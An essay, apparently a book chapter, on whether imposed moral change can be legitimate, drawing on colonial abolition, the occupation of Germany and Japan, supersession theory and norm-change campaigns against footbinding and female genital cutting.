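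The charge that abolition was an excuse for expansion fits the later conquests much better than the naval campaign. Kaufmann and Pape argue that the West African bases had almost no use apart from suppressing the trade, and that nobody in 1807, or even in 1860, could have foreseen their value in the scramble for Africa. A government looking for an excuse to expand would hardly have accepted sixty years of losses first. How each government acted when abolition conflicted with its own interests is also evidence of its motives. Britain kept up its patrols through quarrels with France and the United States, while Lugard protected his alliance with the slaveholders. Bentinck falls somewhere between them. He took a risk with the army by banning sati, but he also wrote that in his predecessors' circumstances he would have tolerated it as they had, because the safety of British rule came first.

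A selfish motive doesn't make a rescue wrong. If Lugard had freed every slave in Sokoto to win a promotion, the slaves would still have been entitled to their freedom. But a government's motives help predict what it will do once in control, so people who give it power because of its promises have reason to care what its motives are.

The argument from rescue also justifies much less than colonial governments claimed. It justifies the force needed to free people and keep them free, but it doesn't entitle the rescuer to stay and rule, just as someone who breaks down a door to free a prisoner may not keep the house. In some places there was a serious danger that slaveholders would recapture freed people as soon as the soldiers left. That would justify a temporary presence, mainly to protect former slaves. But British rule in northern Nigeria lasted until 1960, and for its first three decades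 the government helped masters keep their slaves.

One can also draw too broad a lesson from the campaign's success at sea. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against turning it into a myth, and recommends that liberals use force sparingly and reconsider the alternatives, without expecting those to be easy. A navy could free captives by stopping a ship, but an army that wanted to free slaves on land also had to find them a living, protect them from their former owners and govern without those owners' help.

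## Re-education and democratization in occupied Germany and Japan

The Allied armies that occupied Germany and Japan in 1945 set out to remove much of the old leadership and change what everyone else believed, whereas Lugard had left northern Nigeria's slaveholders in power because he needed them to govern. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies, and people who think outsiders can impose better values usually cite these two cases first.

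The occupiers used force to disarm and punish, law to change institutions, and persuasion to change beliefs. The force is easiest to defend because it ended regimes that were killing millions of people. The process criterion applies mainly to the persuasion and to laws the occupiers designed partly to change minds.

### Trials, questionnaires and schoolbooks in Germany

The Allies divided Germany into four zones, and the Americans had especially ambitious plans for theirs. An international court at Nuremberg tried 22 leading Nazis, and in October 1946 it sentenced 12 to death and acquitted three. American judges then tried 177 more officials, doctors, generals and industrialists. These trials punished conduct, but the prosecutors also wanted Germans to learn what the regime had done, and they relied heavily on the regime's own documents.

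For most Germans, denazification meant filling in forms. People who held or wanted responsible jobs in the American zone answered 131 questions about their careers, their memberships and how they had voted in 1932 and 1933. In March 1946 German tribunals took over, and about 13 million adults filled in a shorter form. The tribunals judged about 950,000 people. They classed fewer than 2,000 as major offenders and about half as "followers", who usually paid a fine. The accused collected testimonials from priests and neighbours, which Germans called Persil certificates after a washing powder.

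The denazification tribunals were a poor way to change anyone's values. They rewarded people for sounding sorry, so a man who wanted his job back had an incentive to say he had never believed in Nazism. Dismissing a Nazi judge still protected the people who would have come before him in court, whatever he went on believing.

The Americans closed the existing newspapers and licensed new ones. They chose editors without a Nazi past and often put people from different parties in charge of the same paper. Editors could not attack the occupying powers, and licensing lasted until 1949. The press was restricted, but it was far more informative than it had been under Goebbels.

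The occupiers withdrew Nazi textbooks from schools and dismissed so many teachers that they soon had to let some return. They also wanted to replace the German system of sorting children at about age ten into academic and vocational schools. Bavaria's education minister, Alois Hundhammer, a Catholic conservative whom the Nazis had held in Dachau, delayed this reform until the Americans gave up. German politicians wrote West Germany's constitution, including its unamendable clause, but the Western Allies set conditions and had to approve it.

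### A constitution drafted in a week

In Japan the American commander, General Douglas MacArthur, governed through the existing Japanese government. In February 1946 he rejected its cautious proposals for constitutional reform and told his staff to draft a new constitution, which they did in about a week. Their draft moved sovereignty from the emperor to the people and renounced war. Article 14 bans discrimination "because of race, creed, sex, social status or family origin". Beate Sirota, a 22-year-old who had grown up in Tokyo, drafted the clauses on women's rights. One of these became Article 24, which bases marriage on mutual consent and the equality of husband and wife. American officials told Japanese ministers that accepting the draft would help protect the emperor, whom some Allied governments wanted to put on trial.

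The text was therefore coercive in origin, but its adoption was less so. The lower house that debated it came from the election of April 1946, the first in which Japanese women could vote. About two-thirds of eligible women voted, and 39 women won seats, more than in any later election to that house until 2005. Members debated the draft for months and added a right to a minimum standard of living. In August they approved the constitution by 421 votes to 8. It had still not been amended 75 years after it took effect.

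The occupiers' demand that Japan let women vote made the local procedure fairer, as the Federal Court's ruling did in Appenzell Innerrhoden. The demand also came from within Japan, where Ichikawa Fusae had campaigned for women's suffrage since the 1920s. The cabinet agreed to it in October 1945, shortly before MacArthur ordered it.

The land reform of October 1946 had local supporters too. Officials in the agriculture ministry had wanted to help tenant farmers before the war, and had already drafted a milder law. Under the October law, the government bought all the farmland of landlords who lived elsewhere, and all but about a hectare of the tenanted land of most resident landlords, then sold it to the tenants. Inflation made the landlords' compensation worth very little. The tenanted share of farmland fell from nearly half to about a tenth. The reform didn't depend on persuading the tenants,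 but a farmer who no longer fears eviction can more easily vote and speak against the biggest landowner in his village.

Censorship was the worst fault in the process. In *Embracing Defeat* (1999), the historian John Dower describes an American censorship office that employed over 6,000 people at its height, spot-checked some 330 million letters and listened to about 800,000 telephone calls. Newspapers could not criticise MacArthur, reveal that Americans had written the constitution, or mention that censorship existed. Readers were therefore expected to judge their country's new constitution without being told who had written it. Some politicians knew or guessed, but that did not make the public debate well informed.

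### What Germans and Japanese told pollsters

The American authorities in Germany began polling within months of the surrender. Their interviewers asked a cross-section of adults in the American Zone and in Berlin whether National Socialism had been a bad idea, or a good idea badly carried out. Merritt and Merritt (1970), in *Trends in Attitudes toward National Socialism*, give these percentages:

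| Date | Good idea, badly carried out | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| November 1945 | 53 | 41 |
| July 1946 | 42 | 48 |
| August 1947 | 55 | 35 |

Single polls fluctuate, but the average did not fall between 1945 and 1947. *Trends in German Public Opinion*, a report by the American military government (OMGUS), states that an average of 52 per cent chose "good idea" in 1947 when asked about National Socialism, two points more than in 1945. Two years of trials, questionnaires and licensed newspapers had not visibly reduced approval of the Nazi idea.

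A respondent who chose "good idea" might have been thinking of full employment or national unity and been appalled by the murders, but the question did not allow him to make that distinction. He was also speaking to people who worked for the occupier, which would tend to make approval look lower than it was. Hunger may also have affected the answers, since the 1947 polls came during and after a terrible winter. Still, the answers were consistent with other attitudes. In July 1947, as Merritt and Merritt report, people who tended to excuse National Socialism preferred economic security to liberty by 70 per cent to 22. Young people were among the most favourable to Nazism. In August 1947, 68 per cent of those under 30 thought it a good idea badly carried out.

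Resentment of the occupation only partly explains some Germans' approval of Nazism. In surveys up to December 1946, about 35 per cent of people felt the occupation was a humiliation and about 55 per cent did not, according to OMGUS. As the occupation ended, a growing number of Germans called Nazism a good idea, according to an American survey described in a June 1949 news agency report, reprinted in Papers Past's *German View of Nazi-ism*.

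West German opinion did change, but mostly later. The Allensbach polling institute asked whether Hitler would have been one of the greatest German statesmen if not for the war. The share who said yes fell from 48 per cent in 1955 to 32 per cent in 1967. The share who said a country is better off with several parties than with one rose from 53 per cent in 1950 to 92 per cent in 1978.

West Germans may have supported democracy without much enthusiasm in the 1950s. For *The Civic Culture* (1963), the American political scientists Gabriel Almond and Sidney Verba surveyed about a thousand people in each of five countries, asking what they were most proud of in their country. Only 7 per cent of West Germans named their political institutions, compared with 85 per cent of Americans and 46 per cent of Britons. More West Germans, 33 per cent, named the economy. By 1978 the West German figure for political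 institutions had risen to 31 per cent.

Japanese polls show early support for some of the reforms. In May 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi* surveyed 2,000 mostly educated people about the draft constitution. Of these, 85 per cent favoured keeping the emperor only as a symbol, and 70 per cent thought the clause renouncing war was necessary. The respondents did not represent the country, and they read a censored press.

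The best long series is a survey of "national character" that Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics has run every five years since 1953. One question is whether, if good political leaders appear, people should leave matters to them instead of discussing things among themselves. In 1953, 43 per cent agreed and 38 per cent disagreed. By 1978, 32 per cent agreed and 58 per cent disagreed. Another is whether respondents would rather be reborn as a man or a woman. In 1958, eleven years after the equality clause gave women equal rights in law, 64 per cent of women would have chosen to be men and 27 per cent to be women. In 2013, 71 per cent chose to be women.

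### Why opinion changed

Total defeat probably helps explain why so few Germans or Japanese resisted the occupiers. In 1918 the fighting ended with hardly any German territory in enemy hands, so nationalists could claim that traitors at home had betrayed an unbeaten army, a claim nobody could make in 1945. Defeat doesn't explain the later change in values, because half of those polled two years afterward still thought Nazism a good idea. East Germans also lost the same war as West Germans, but then lived under a very different system.

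Defeat and a new threat may together have helped democracy survive in West Germany and Japan. In *An Occupation with Democratization*, Mathewson (2013) compares Germany after both world wars with Japan and Korea, and tries to explain why imposed democracies survive by looking at international threats and relations between the occupiers and the new government. After 1945, fear of the Soviet Union gave West Germans and Japanese conservatives a reason to stay on good terms with the Americans, whereas Germans had no such reason to value the victors of 1918.

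Prosperity fits the timing better. Support for a multi-party system rose during the boom of the 1950s and 1960s, and Almond and Verba's results suggest that many West Germans first valued their state for the living standards it provided. But although the far-right NPD won seats in several state parliaments when a recession came in 1966 and 1967, it fell short of the federal parliament in 1969, with 4.3 per cent of the vote. Pride in the political system was also much higher in 1978, after growth had slowed, than in 1959. So prosperity may have allowed time for support for democracy to grow until it no longer depended on prosperity.

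Younger people replacing older ones can't fully explain the change either. Among the adults polled in 1947, the young were the most favourable to Nazism, since they had grown up with it. Those aged 18 to 29 then were between 49 and 60 in 1978, when 92 per cent of the country preferred having several parties. The two polls used different questions, but a great many of these people must have changed their minds as adults.

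Both countries had earlier experience of democracy. German men and women elected their parliament from 1919 until the Nazis took over, and Japan had party governments in the 1920s and gave all adult men the vote in 1925. The Tobin Project's *When Democracy Breaks* classes both countries as clear cases in which democracy returned only after an outside power had won a war and installed a new structure. But the occupiers found people who knew how to run a democracy. West Germany's first chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had been mayor of Cologne until 1933, and the Social Democrats' leader, Kurt Schumacher, had sat in parliament before spending about ten years in concentration camps.

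The historian Konrad Jarausch, in *After Hitler* (English edition 2006), treats the change in Germany as a learning process that took decades. In his account, the Allies began it but Germans had to continue it themselves, and much of the questioning came in the 1960s. After years of effort by the prosecutor Fritz Bauer, a German court in Frankfurt began trying men who had worked at Auschwitz in 1963, and students were soon asking their parents what they had done. Dower likewise rejects the idea that the Japanese merely received democracy from MacArthur. He describes teachers, trade unionists, writers and ordinary letter-writers who used the defeat for their own purposes, often going further than the Americans liked.

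This seems the most convincing account, because it fits the dates. Force and law changed who governed within a few years. The larger recorded changes in opinion came after the tribunals and censors had gone, when people could argue about the past without risking a job or a licence. It is hard to imagine Bauer prosecuting anyone if the Nazis had stayed in power, but the evidence can't show how much of the change in opinion would have happened without the occupation.

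### Values that outlast the regime that taught them

Defenders of the occupations often point out that the new values lasted. However, values that the Nazis taught lasted too.

In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used national surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. The surveys asked whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. Voigtländer and Voth classed respondents as committed antisemites if they chose one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to all three questions. About 4 per cent of all respondents met this definition. Among people born in the 1930s the share was about 10 per cent, more than double that among people born in the 1920s or the 1940s.

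People born in the 1920s also had more negative views of Jews on average, but the men among them were not unusually likely to be committed antisemites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had joined the Waffen-SS and died in the war.

Indoctrination worked best where it confirmed what people already thought. The increase was largest in districts that had voted for antisemitic parties between 1890 and 1912. Local numbers of radios, cinema seats and party members made no measurable difference, so Voigtländer and Voth infer by elimination that schools and youth organisations were responsible, since these reached children everywhere. But a child born in 1939 was only six when the war ended, and people of that age also lived through bombing, flight and hunger. The link with voting before 1914 makes it less likely that hardship explains the increase, but doesn't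 rule it out. More hopefully, about nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the definition.

The second example is East Germany, where Communists governed for four decades under Soviet protection and taught a value that is not obviously bad, that the state should provide for people's welfare. In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that after reunification in 1990 East Germans favoured state intervention more than West Germans did, especially if they were older. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the difference to disappear in one to two generations. According to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, about a third of the difference arose because the East was poorer and so gained more from redistribution.

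Their estimate now looks too short. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017 to those from 1997 and 2002. Respondents said whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of families and of people who are unemployed, sick, old or in need of care. In 1997 easterners were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than similar westerners to choose the state. The gap narrowed by 2002 but much more slowly afterwards, when individuals on average hardly converged at all. At the later pace, views about the sick would take another 98 years to converge. Part of the narrowing came from westerners moving towards the eastern view. People born after reunification to eastern parents still leaned towards the state, wherever they lived.

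Some economists object that East and West Germany differed before the division and that the people who fled west before 1961 were not typical. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln answer that the gap is wider among people who lived longer under communism, which earlier regional differences would not easily explain.

A value's persistence therefore shows that it is being passed on somehow, through schools, parents or neighbours, which can happen whether the value is good, bad or disputed. In *Hatred transformed*, Voigtländer and Voth recall their finding that towns which saw pogroms around 1350, during the Black Death, were still more antisemitic than other towns in the 1920s. Lasting six centuries did not make that hatred legitimate, nor was German democracy after 1919 less legitimate because it lasted only 14 years.

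A defender of the occupations might say that the values they instilled should be judged by whether they survive open criticism. West German democracy did survive it, but so did the antisemitism of the committed minority, most of whom had lived for decades in a country whose schools, courts and newspapers condemned it. Survival under criticism is better evidence than survival under censorship, but it doesn't show that people hold a value because of good reasons or came to it fairly. Whether later freedom can make up for a change that began by force is a separate question.

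### The other occupations and coups

Germany and Japan also had unusually favorable conditions for democratization. In *Forced to Be Free*, Monten and Downes (2013) examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which one state removed another's leader by force or threat. Intervening states that also built democratic institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, had little success unless the target country was already economically developed, was fairly homogeneous, and had some experience of representative government. Germany and Japan met all of these conditions, unlike Iraq and Afghanistan.

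*Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, by the same two researchers in International Security, reports that the countries in these cases on average gained little democracy compared with similar countries that nobody had invaded or subverted. Interventions by democracies did no better than interventions by dictatorships. Removing a leader but leaving his institutions in place worked worst, as in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973. France, Belgium and the Netherlands became democracies again in 1945, but the Allies were restoring governments that Germany had overthrown, so these cases reveal little about creating democracy where there was none.

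Elections and new constitutions were followed by democracy in Germany and Japan, but the same measures have often failed to produce it elsewhere. Someone who studied only the two successes might therefore wrongly conclude that these measures were what caused democracy. Countries that are easy to invade also tend to be poor and weak, so governments are most tempted to impose democracy where it is least likely to work.

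The statistical case is not conclusive. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, notes that efforts to change institutions were associated with more democracy in the simplest comparisons. The effect became statistically weak only when Downes and Monten compared each case with a similar country. He agrees that this is the better test, but the weak result does not rule out an effect. He also objects that they leave out peace settlements such as the one in Bosnia, and cases such as El Salvador, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise without removing its leader. Including these might make outside pressure look more effective, although including failed attempts at regime change would make it look less so.

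Later work has mostly confirmed the pessimistic view. *Persistent Failure* (Malis, Querubin and Satyanath, 2020) reviews research on many kinds of foreign intervention and finds that these interventions overwhelmingly fail to achieve their stated aims. It suggests that this may partly reflect measurement and selection problems, or mistaken assumptions about what the intervening governments really wanted. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, concludes that regime change makes civil war more likely. Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous* reports that he counted about 120 cases since 1816, a third of which were followed by civil war within ten years.

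*Liberal Democratic Institutions Generally Improve After US Military Intervention (Post-Cold War)*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, presents a dissenting view. It looks at seven countries where American forces intervened after 1990 and finds that their scores on an index of liberal democracy generally rose. But the post mainly compares each country with its own past. Many countries became more democratic in the 1990s without an invasion, and a country near the bottom of an index has little room to fall.

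All these studies measure institutions, and institutions can change long before values do. West Germany had free elections and a democratic constitution by 1949. In 1951 the Allensbach institute asked West Germans when in the twentieth century their country had been best off. Forty-five per cent chose the years before 1914, 42 per cent the years of Nazi rule before the war, and 2 per cent the present.

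## Whether a forced change can become legitimate later

By the late 1970s nearly all West Germans preferred having several parties to having one. Many of them had first heard the case for democracy from a conquering army, or from newspapers that the army licensed. The value still had that origin, but people now held it under different conditions. They could read attacks on democracy, vote for parties that disliked it, and argue about it with their children.

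Conversely, a person can adopt a belief freely and later stop holding it freely. For example, a woman might join a religious community after years of careful thought and find, ten years later, that its leaders read her letters and keep critical books from her.

### Criticism and reversal

A value's bad origin matters mainly because nobody checked whether the value was good, and because the person may be stuck with something that isn't really hers. Both worries fade if she can later examine the value, hear the case against it and give it up without losing much. If she keeps it, she does so for reasons she has now. Some argument like this must be right, because otherwise nobody could legitimately hold a value learned in childhood.

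The objection is that coercion may have shaped the people who later judge the change. An occupier who rewrites the schoolbooks, for example, also influences those who will decide whether the new books were an improvement. The English philosopher Bernard Williams included this worry in his theory of when state power is legitimate. According to *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022), Williams held that people's acceptance of a ruler's justification doesn't count if the ruler's own coercive power produced it. Indoctrination through compulsory schooling is an example. The justification is then circular, because it relies on the power it is supposed to justify.

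Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* describes Williams's test as a counterfactual question about whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. West Germany provides some evidence, since support for democracy grew there after the censors and tribunals had gone. This shows that force was no longer sustaining the belief, but force may still have helped to create it.

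Aytac thinks Williams's principle excludes too much. Some citizens may accept a state because its power over other people is part of their own identity. State power would then have produced their acceptance without anyone coercing them. Williams put the point more narrowly elsewhere, saying that people lose their reason to accept a moral claim if they learn that somebody's power is the *sole* reason they accept it.

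The word "sole" matters for someone like Habermas, who was 15 when Germany surrendered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* reports that the Nuremberg trials and the news of the Holocaust shook him deeply, and that in 1979 he called himself "a product of 'reeducation'". Allied power brought him the evidence, but it was good evidence whoever presented it, and he could cite it as his reason for rejecting Nazism. He later used his judgment against very different opponents, attacking Heidegger in print in 1953 for republishing a remark in praise of the Nazi movement, and criticising student protesters in 1968 for provoking the authorities into violence. A pupil who can cite only what his teachers told him, and what would happen if he disagreed, is in a much worse position. So the argument from later freedom survives the objection, but only if that freedom includes access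 to evidence and arguments that the coercer doesn't control.

Later gratitude is weaker evidence than this. Beth may sincerely thank the dean who had her brainwashed, but she is judging him by values he chose for her. Her gratitude can't settle the matter, because indoctrination would then be easier to defend the more thorough it was. But gratitude must count for something, or no adult could vouch for her own upbringing. It seems reasonable to give it more weight the more easily the person could have come to reject the change, for example where others with the same schooling have rejected what it taught them without suffering for it.

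### Stolen waterholes

Philosophers have worked out a similar argument in more detail for stolen land. Waldron (2004) argues in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that changed circumstances can make a situation just even though it began unjustly, which he calls supersession. He imagines several groups on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. One group, out of greed, forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole and refuses to share its own. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except the neighbour's. Any group without water is now entitled to a share of it, including the intruders, so their use of it is no longer unjust.

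Waldron's real example is New Zealand, where the British acquired most of the South Island, about 34 million acres, from the Ngai Tahu for just over £14,750. Since 1840 the country's population has grown roughly twentyfold, Maori and Europeans have intermarried, and most people live in cities. Waldron does not find it credible that justice still requires the distribution of land it required then. He does not think that time alone changes what justice requires, and he thinks some changes in circumstances could make an old injustice worse. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton replies that Waldron establishes only that supersession is possible in limited circumstances, and doubts that these hold for the colonisation of Australia.

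Many people object that supersession rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough. Waldron answers that an ongoing injustice should be stopped and reversed now, even if it might become just later. But once circumstances have changed, he thinks it would be wrong to withhold what justice then requires in order to deter other wrongdoers. That would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals. The same answer applies to values. A government indoctrinating children today can't defend itself by predicting that they will be free to disagree in thirty years.

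Part of the model applies well to forced moral change. Waldron considers the intruders' infant children, who would die of thirst if they had to walk to another waterhole. They are there because of an injustice, but they didn't commit it. A West German born in 1950 likewise imposed nothing on anyone, and she has no duty to give up her democratic convictions because Americans once controlled her parents' newspapers.

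People can sensibly ask whether land should go back to its former owners, because it can. Giving a population its old beliefs back, though, would take a second round of re-education. The most anyone can do is leave people free to return to the old values themselves.

The other difference concerns the standard of judgment. Everyone on the plain can see that the water has gone and why it matters, whether or not they share the intruders' outlook. In an occupied country, the standards people use to decide whether the change was good also change. Christie, an Indigenous legal scholar in Canada, raises a version of this problem even about land in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. Christie objects that arguments for supersession take non-Indigenous ideas of property, justice and morally relevant change for granted, and so help to push Indigenous ideas out of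 the discussion. The problem is worse when the victims have lost the outlook from which they would have objected. Also, the drought gives the intruders a claim to water, but no shortage can give outsiders a claim on other people's beliefs. If an imposed value becomes legitimate, it must be because people can now examine and reject it.

### Two constitutions without a referendum

Neither the West German nor the Japanese constitution went to a popular vote. In West Germany this was partly the Germans' own choice. The Allies had proposed a referendum, but the heads of the state governments preferred to let the state parliaments decide, because they feared that a referendum would make the division of the country look permanent. Ten of the eleven parliaments approved the Basic Law in May 1949, and Bavaria's rejected it. In Japan, parliament approved a text that had begun as an American draft.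 East Germany held a referendum on its 1968 constitution and announced that more than 94 per cent of the electorate had voted for it, so holding a referendum does little to guarantee legitimacy.

Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, asks whether an imposed constitution that works well can be legitimate. He thinks the question looks hopeless only if legitimacy is something a constitution either achieves at a particular moment or doesn't. On that view, a founding vote is legitimate only if an earlier legitimate vote approved its rules. That earlier vote would need the same approval, and so on without end, so no constitution could be legitimate. The American amendments that ended slavery and extended citizenship would also be illegitimate, because Americans adopted them under a constitution that had excluded the slaves.

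Zurn proposes instead that legitimacy is a matter of degree and that a political system earns it over time. Waldron similarly says in *Supersession* that the extent of supersession is a matter of degree. But if degree were all that mattered, a despot could claim to be merely less legitimate than everyone else. Zurn therefore adds a condition from Habermas, who described constitutional history as a "self-correcting learning process". The system must have a record of correcting its faults, and its present institutions must make further correction likely.

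West Germany soon had such a record. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can amend the Basic Law, and they have done so more than 60 times, including since reunification. One clause puts some principles beyond amendment, but Article 146 allows the German people to freely adopt a new constitution. Some politicians wanted to use Article 146 in 1990, but the government extended the Basic Law to the East instead.

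Japan is a harder case because its constitution went unamended for at least 75 years. An amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a majority in a referendum, and parliament passed no law on how to hold that referendum until 2007. The lack of amendments could mean that most people were content with the text, or only that a large minority could block any change. But the Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed for most of the period since 1955, has called for revision since it was founded, and its politicians have been free to tell voters that Americans wrote the text. Many Japanese therefore probably knew of these objections and still wanted to keep the constitution. It has survived decades of open criticism, though it has less of a record of being corrected than Germany's.

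### Five rules

Even if a forced change can become legitimate later, people still need a rule for judging it when someone proposes it. Five possible rules follow.

Under the outcome-alone rule, a change is acceptable if and only if the resulting values or practices are better than the old ones. The best argument for this rule is that moral change matters because of what happens to people. A slave freed by an army is as free as one freed any other way. The worst case for the rule is that it would allow a government to secretly put a drug in the water supply to make everyone kinder, as long as the drug worked.

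Under the **process-alone** rule, a change is acceptable if and only if people reached it with good information and without force or manipulation, or decided on it in a fair vote. Missionaries, commissars and colonial governors have all been sure that their values were better, and this rule does not permit any of them to impose those values. Its worst case is a fair vote to enslave a small minority whose members had equal votes.

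One position is that a change is acceptable if and only if it passes both of the tests above. Nobody can then complain about how it was done or what it did. But this lets slaveholders block abolition indefinitely by refusing to free anyone voluntarily, since any abolition by force would fail the test of process.

**Process within outcome limits.** A change is acceptable if and only if it came about in the right way and violates nobody's basic rights. It doesn't have to be an improvement. This rule lets people govern themselves and make mistakes while protecting those the mistakes could hurt most. Like the rule that requires both, it rules out abolition by war. It can also permit great cruelty if the limits are too narrow, as when a fair vote legalises torturing animals and the list of basic rights covers only human beings.

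**Force may be used only to remove barriers to free deliberation.** Under this rule, a change is acceptable if and only if people reached it through free deliberation and any force involved only removed barriers to that deliberation, such as censorship, terror or exclusion from the vote. The argument for the rule is that anyone who values free discussion has a reason to break up a system of threats that prevents it. The worst case for the rule is a society that debates with perfect freedom and decides to keep leaving unwanted babies to die. Because there is no barrier to remove, the rule forbids anyone to rescue the babies by force.

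The table applies these rules to each change as it was first made, leaving aside any legitimacy it gained later. For Germany, that means 1945 to 1949.

| | Outcome alone | Process alone | Both required | Process within outcome limits | Force only to remove barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sati ban** | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| **Occupied Germany** | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| **Proposition 8** | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
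| **Civil rights protest** | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| **East German schooling** | Disputed | No | No | No | No |

The sati ban fails three of the rules, which is surprising because almost nobody wants it undone. A defender of process can reply that Bentinck mostly stopped conduct and left values alone, but this reply needs a separate principle about rescue, which none of the rules contains. The rule about barriers supports part of the ban, because relatives who drugged or tied up a widow prevented her from deciding. It does not support the ban on helping a widow who had made up her own mind.

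By the same rule, the result for the occupation of Germany is mixed. The occupying powers allowed more open discussion by ending Nazi control of the press and courts, but they restricted part of it again by forbidding editors to attack them. If we judge by outcome alone, the answer is "yes" because of changes in practices and institutions, since Germans' opinion of Nazism had hardly changed by 1947.

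Proposition 8 satisfies the rule about barriers because nobody used force and both sides campaigned freely. The rule doesn't limit what people decide once they are free to discuss it. This is a serious gap, which outcome limits would partly fill. Whether Proposition 8 breaks those limits depends on whether equal access to marriage is a basic right. I think it is, but voters disagreed on that very question.

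Civil rights protest fails all three rules that demand a clean process, because boycotts and sit-ins put pressure on people. But it is odd to judge a process by this pressure and ignore the threats that had silenced Black residents. This seems to me the best reason to prefer the rule about barriers to the stricter ones.

Requiring a moral change to pass both tests rejects all five cases. The best kind of change passes both, but requiring this of every change would rule out much of what people now count as progress.

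East German schooling is rated "disputed" when judged by outcome alone, because people reasonably disagree about how far the state should provide for the sick, the old and the unemployed. It clearly fails the other four rules, since pupils could not openly defend rival views. But those verdicts apply to the schooling, not to easterners' views today. Easterners have had a free press and free elections since 1990, and many still prefer a generous state. Anyone who thinks later freedom made West Germans' support for democracy legitimate should say the same about this preference, even if they don't share it.

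### What a justified wrong leaves behind

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who is caught in a blizzard, breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does the right thing, but he still owes the owner for the furniture. Philosophers call this kind of debt a moral remainder. A justified act can still wrong somebody, and the wrong leaves duties of apology or repair. By apologising, the person who acted admits that the other person had a claim, without saying that it should have prevailed.

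Without the idea of moral remainder, a verdict of "good outcome, bad process" sounds as if the two balance out, or as if the good result cancelled the complaint. The idea adds the questions of who still has a complaint, against whom, and what would answer it. The government of Bengal was right to stop the burnings, but it closed off the only escape that some poor widows saw, so it owed them a way to live. The American army was right to remove Nazis from power, but it also interned roughly 100,000 Germans without trial, and it owed those it held by mistake an apology and compensation.

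Not everyone who loses from a justified change has such a claim. An editor who lost his newspaper because he used it to incite hatred of Jews had no right to keep doing so. A Birmingham shopkeeper who privately favoured integration is more sympathetic, because city law required him to segregate and the boycott still cost him money. But his customers never owed him their business, so it is hard to see what they would have to repair.

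Victims can still be owed something after an injustice has been superseded. Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances can end a claim to get something back without ending a claim to repair for having lost it. Waldron also thinks that people can properly demand apologies for historic injustice, and that the victims' descendants may be due at least symbolic compensation. The distinction between return and repair is especially useful for values, because nobody can hand back a former outlook, but a government can still admit how it replaced one.

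Delay makes repair harder because, as Garner (2024) points out in *A troubled inheritance*, it is difficult to say who owes what to whom once the wrongdoers and the wronged are dead. A British apology today would reach none of the widows whom Bentinck's government left destitute. A government can still tell later generations the truth about where their values and institutions came from, something the American censors in Japan prevented.

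## Outside campaigns to change a community's norms

The Allies had armies to back up their schoolbooks, but most outsiders who want to change a community's values have only money, information and persuasion. Researchers have studied one such effort, the international campaign against female genital cutting, in unusual detail. Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. It ranges from a prick to infibulation, in which the cutter removes tissue and closes the wound, leaving only a small opening. More than 230 million living girls and women have undergone some form of it, according to *When Survivors Lead*, by the campaigners Dahir and Menganyi (2026).

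### How a disliked practice survives

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri calls a rule a social norm if enough people prefer to follow it when they expect most of the people who matter to them to follow it, and believe those people think they should too. Neither condition depends on whether they approve of the rule themselves. Suppose eight of the ten mothers in a hamlet privately dislike cutting. Each sees that the others cut their daughters and hears nobody object, so she wrongly assumes she is alone, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. She then cuts her own daughter, which helps mislead the other nine.

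An outsider who only helps these mothers learn each other's views doesn't bypass anyone's judgment. But if eight of the ten sincerely favoured cutting, learning this would strengthen the practice.

### Footbinding and the pledge

The most influential proposal for breaking such a norm is Mackie's *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). Chinese families began binding a girl's feet when she was about six to eight, bending four toes under the sole and wrapping the foot tightly for years. The custom lasted about a thousand years, and imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed. Mackie argues that even parents who hated footbinding did it because they expected other families to refuse a daughter-in-law with natural feet.

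A simple version of this reasoning, which economists later applied to cutting, shows how the trap works. Let a successful marriage be worth *b* to a family and let the practice cost it *c*. Families meet at random, and a match succeeds only if both follow the same practice. If a share *p* of families keep the practice, the expected payoffs are:

- keeping the practice: *pb* − *c*
- giving it up: (1 − *p*)*b*

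The two are equal when *p* = (*b* + *c*)/2*b*. With *b* = 10 and *c* = 2, that is 60 per cent. If more than 60 per cent of families keep the practice, the rest do better by joining them, and eventually everyone follows it and gets 8. If fewer do, the practice disappears and everyone gets 10. No single family can move the group from the first result to the second.

A pledge lets families give up footbinding together. They promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so their children can marry one another. Mackie distinguishes the number of families needed to make the pledge worthwhile from the larger number needed to lead everyone else to stop. Once the smaller group exists, its members have a reason to recruit, since each new family adds possible spouses. They can also publicise the harm of footbinding, which reduces that larger number.

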